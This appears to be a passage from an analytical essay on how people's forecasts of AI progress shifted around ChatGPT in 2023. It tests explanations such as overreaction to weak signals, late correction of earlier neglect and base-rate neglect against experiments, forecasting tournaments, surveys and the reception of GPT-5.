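Overreaction and underreaction can come from the same habit. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people that two possibilities were equally likely and gave them a signal that was correct with a stated probability, using 16 different values. After a signal that is correct 55% of the time, the right answer is 55%. People's answers were too extreme when the signal was correct less than about 64% of the time, which is a Bayes factor of about 1.8 (0.64 / 0.36), and too cautious above that. They treated very weak signals as roughly twice as strong as they were.

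Augenblick and colleagues summarise the pattern with a formula, which in natural logarithms is

log of the factor people act on = 0.88 × (log of the true factor)^0.76

Applied to the invented factors for the follower, it gives:

| Release | True factor | Factor people would act on | Follower's correct belief | Belief with this bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4 | 3.1 | 80% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 | 1.3 | 83% | 80% |
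| GPT-4 | 2 | 1.9 | 91% | 88% |

She neglects GPT-3 a little and overreacts slightly to ChatGPT, as several of the explanations predict. But ChatGPT still moves her by only about four points instead of three, so this bias alone can't explain a 30-point jump in somebody who knew the earlier work.

Repetition might compound an overreaction to weak evidence. Suppose a reader sees 20 posts about ChatGPT in a week, each of which should multiply her odds by 1.02. Together they should multiply her odds by about 1.5, but if she overreacts to each one in turn, they multiply them by 2.4. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people gave too little weight to the number of signals they received, which would reduce this effect. But 20 posts about the same chatbot are not 20 independent signals, so even 1.5 may be too high.

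The same pattern appeared when real money was at stake. In sports betting and options on US shares, Augenblick and colleagues found that prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and daily news carried little information about it, and too little when the outcome was close. For most people in 2023, powerful AI was a distant outcome, so there is reason to suspect that many reactions to individual releases were too strong, even if the overall change was in the right direction.

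### Whether forecasts made before ChatGPT were too slow

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides one of the best records of what people expected just before ChatGPT. Over four months, 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. They could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Their forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

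*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. To count as advanced AI, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn an old video game. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus forecast 2028 for an easier target and 2040 for a harder one, the latter 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' date.

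Nobody can score those dates yet, but the tournament also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
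| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives four Bayes factors in favour of the experts' view, each between about 2 and 4. Multiplying them gives about 65, but this assumes the four results were independent. They all depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so the true factor is probably much closer to the factor from any one result.

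Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error. The superforecasters weren't careless either, since they were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions scored so far. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

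The participants underestimated the pace of progress, but that doesn't establish that they had neglected evidence. The gold medal depended on reasoning models, which OpenAI first released two years after the tournament, and even a well-informed person could have given it a low probability. The forecasts for the MATH score are stronger evidence of neglect. Google had published Minerva's record on that test four months before forecasts closed, and the result had shown how far the forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's contest had underestimated progress. The XPT participants had time to learn from that error but largely repeated it.

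An older set of forecasts did better. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would manage various narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or explaining their moves in a game. A scoring of these answers as of February 2023 judged that the researchers had expected 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then, and that 10 were. The researchers' Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, was 0.21. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers would have scored worse if their predicted times had all been 1.5 times as long (0.26) or shorter by the same factor (0.29).

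This is weak support for the researchers' calibration. Readers disputed several judgements, including whether AI could win at the video game StarCraft or write a good school essay. After revisions, and with Microsoft's Bing chatbot included, the tally became 11 tasks against an expected 9, and the researchers scored 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. Still, the 2016 group had not expected progress on narrow tasks to be much slower than it was.

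The researchers who answered in 2022 seem to have done worse at the same exercise. They predicted that some tasks were several years away, but ChatGPT performed them within months, and an AI system had arguably performed at least one before the survey began. Many of the researchers had apparently not kept up with their own field, as we would expect if the reaction in 2023 was a late correction.

If salience pushed people too far in 2023, forecasts made after that year should have predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. They overestimated AI's score on a test of fixing software faults (they forecast 88%, and the result was 81%), but underestimated its scores on tests of operating a computer (60% against 73%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined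 annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. So even this unusually bullish group did not generally overestimate the technology.

They did overestimate public alarm. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Most of the forecasters had joined through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, so they can't represent everyone who changed their minds in 2023. People who were alarmed by ChatGPT but never made a forecast may have been much further off.

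### Whether informed people changed less

If people were responding correctly to new evidence, those who knew the most about earlier models should have changed their views the least after ChatGPT. AI Impacts did not record which papers its respondents had read or which models they had used, so there is no direct comparison between respondents who knew more and less about earlier models, and the indirect comparisons give conflicting results.

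People who followed language models closely had mostly changed their forecasts before 2023. Much of the change on Metaculus came in the spring and early summer of 2022, and Cotra published her revision that August. The superforecasters had just spent four months studying the subject when ChatGPT came out, and it apparently did not alarm them at first. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, they gave a 13% chance that AI able to fully replace human labour, or to transform the world as much, would exist by 2070.

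The follow-up is a poor measure of how far beliefs moved, though, because it used different definitions from the tournament and its answers were inconsistent, depending heavily on the question. Hadshar notes that only about 26% of the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

Other knowledgeable people changed their views a great deal after ChatGPT, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who knew more about neural networks than almost anyone. But people can understand how the networks work without having followed what each new model could do or worked out the consequences. Few of the researchers in the 2023 survey had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. An AI expert who works on medical images, for example, may be new to forecasting AI progress.

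Tetlock's study of the stock market allows a similar comparison. Individual investors traded more aggressively on a story when it repeated old news, and prices later reversed more in the shares they traded most. These investors are presumably less likely than professionals to have read the earlier stories. This suggests that old news mainly moves people who haven't seen it before, and that they overreact, perhaps because they assume it is new to everyone else too. Nvidia's one-day fall in January 2025 is harder to classify. The shares fell on a cost figure that DeepSeek had published a month earlier, but R1 itself was also news.

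An investor who buys on old news loses money if the price already reflects it. A newcomer to AI in 2023 faced a somewhat different risk. She could properly base her beliefs on every fact she had just learned, however long others had known it, but she might mistake the date she learned of an advance for the date it happened. If she thought three years of progress had happened in one month, she would expect far too much from the next month.

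### GPT-5 and the opposite reaction

If people overreact to impressive releases, they may also overreact to dull ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users and commentators called it a disappointment, and some took it as a sign that progress was ending.

GPT-5 was close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record was 146.8 in April, when OpenAI released o3. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI later measured for the best reasoning models, the record would have reached about 151 by early August, and GPT-5 is at 150. GPT-5 was also 24 points above GPT-4, a larger gap than the 21 points between GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

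The difference was that progress reached users in smaller steps before GPT-5. InstructGPT and GPT-4 were 14 months apart, and most people had used at most ChatGPT in between. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, regular users had tried GPT-4o, o1, o3 and several strong models from other companies. Somebody moving from o3 to GPT-5 saw an improvement of about three points. Salience depends on contrast with what people are used to, so the same advance attracts less attention when it is spread over many releases. The name GPT-5 added to the problem because people expected a jump like the one they remembered from GPT-4.

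Disappointment with GPT-5 was reasonable for someone who had been wondering whether progress was about to accelerate sharply. If she thought a result on trend had a 30% chance with acceleration and a 60% chance without it, GPT-5 should have halved her odds of acceleration. But for someone wondering whether progress had stalled, a result on trend was evidence against a stall. Those who treated GPT-5 as a sign of a stall were comparing it with people's hopes instead of with the earlier models.

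Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, describe a bias that could produce this reaction. In their model, people give too little weight to what they believed before, so their beliefs follow the latest news and can even weaken after supportive evidence. Take someone who is at odds of 4, or 80%, that scaling goes far, and who sees mildly encouraging evidence with a factor of 1.2. If she gives her prior only half its proper weight, by taking the square root of the odds, she gets

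√4 × 1.2 = 2.4

or about 71%. She has become less confident because of evidence in favour. The same habit would make a person underrate GPT-3 again once the excitement of 2020 had passed, and then feel that she was discovering its abilities for the first time in 2023.

The complaints about GPT-5 show that people were disappointed, but they don't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. AI Impacts had finished its latest survey eight months earlier, so it can't show whether researchers' timelines lengthened. Still, the reception makes it harder to argue that public reactions to AI models follow the evidence closely. ChatGPT caused a sensation although it added little to what its base model could do, and many people saw GPT-5 as a failure when it had kept up a fast trend of improvement.

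### Which explanation fits which group

The tests give mixed results. Forecasts made before ChatGPT underestimated the speed of progress on the benchmarks that the XPT and Steinhardt's contest covered, and beliefs did not fall back after the 2023 shift. Both findings favour late correction or new evidence over double counting. However, the experiments, the betting and options markets, and the reception of GPT-5 suggest that people overreact to single pieces of weak evidence. These findings are compatible if beliefs moved in the right direction in 2023 but some people moved too far on some questions.

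For most of the public, new evidence best explains the rise in concern. Concern in the Pew polls rose mainly in 2023, as millions more people used ChatGPT or heard about it. Few of them had an earlier view of GPT-3, so most were neither correcting an old judgment nor counting the same evidence twice. Salience determined when they learned about language models and may have made them more worried than the evidence justified, but a poll about concern in daily life can't show how much worry was justified.

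The explanation that 2023 corrected earlier neglect fits AI researchers better than any other group. Nearly everything that went into ChatGPT was public when they gave their forecasts in the summer of 2022, and some of those for narrow tasks were already out of date. GPT-4 then provided new evidence, which justified part of the 13-year change.

The most attentive forecasters changed their views before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot explain those changes. Forecasters on Metaculus had new results to respond to in spring 2022, while Cotra relied mainly on reasoning she could have done earlier. Hinton combined such reasoning with a late reaction to PaLM, and GPT-4 gave Bengio new evidence against a view he had published.

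No group in these data clearly double counted the evidence. The people most at risk of doing so had updated correctly in 2020 or early 2022 and were then influenced by the later excitement. Identifying them would require dated forecasts that the same people made before and after it. Some may have counted Bing and GPT-4 as separate evidence, or treated Hinton's and Bengio's alarm as evidence independent of the models that had alarmed them.

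All the evidence that 2023 corrected earlier neglect also concerns what AI can do. Nobody has been able to score beliefs about how dangerous AI will be, and forecasting its capabilities accurately does not seem to make people agree about the danger. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and the size of the long-term risks they expected. Someone who correctly predicted in 2022 that models would soon master competition mathematics had good grounds to trust her next forecast about mathematics, but little reason to think her estimate of extinction risk was better than anyone else's.
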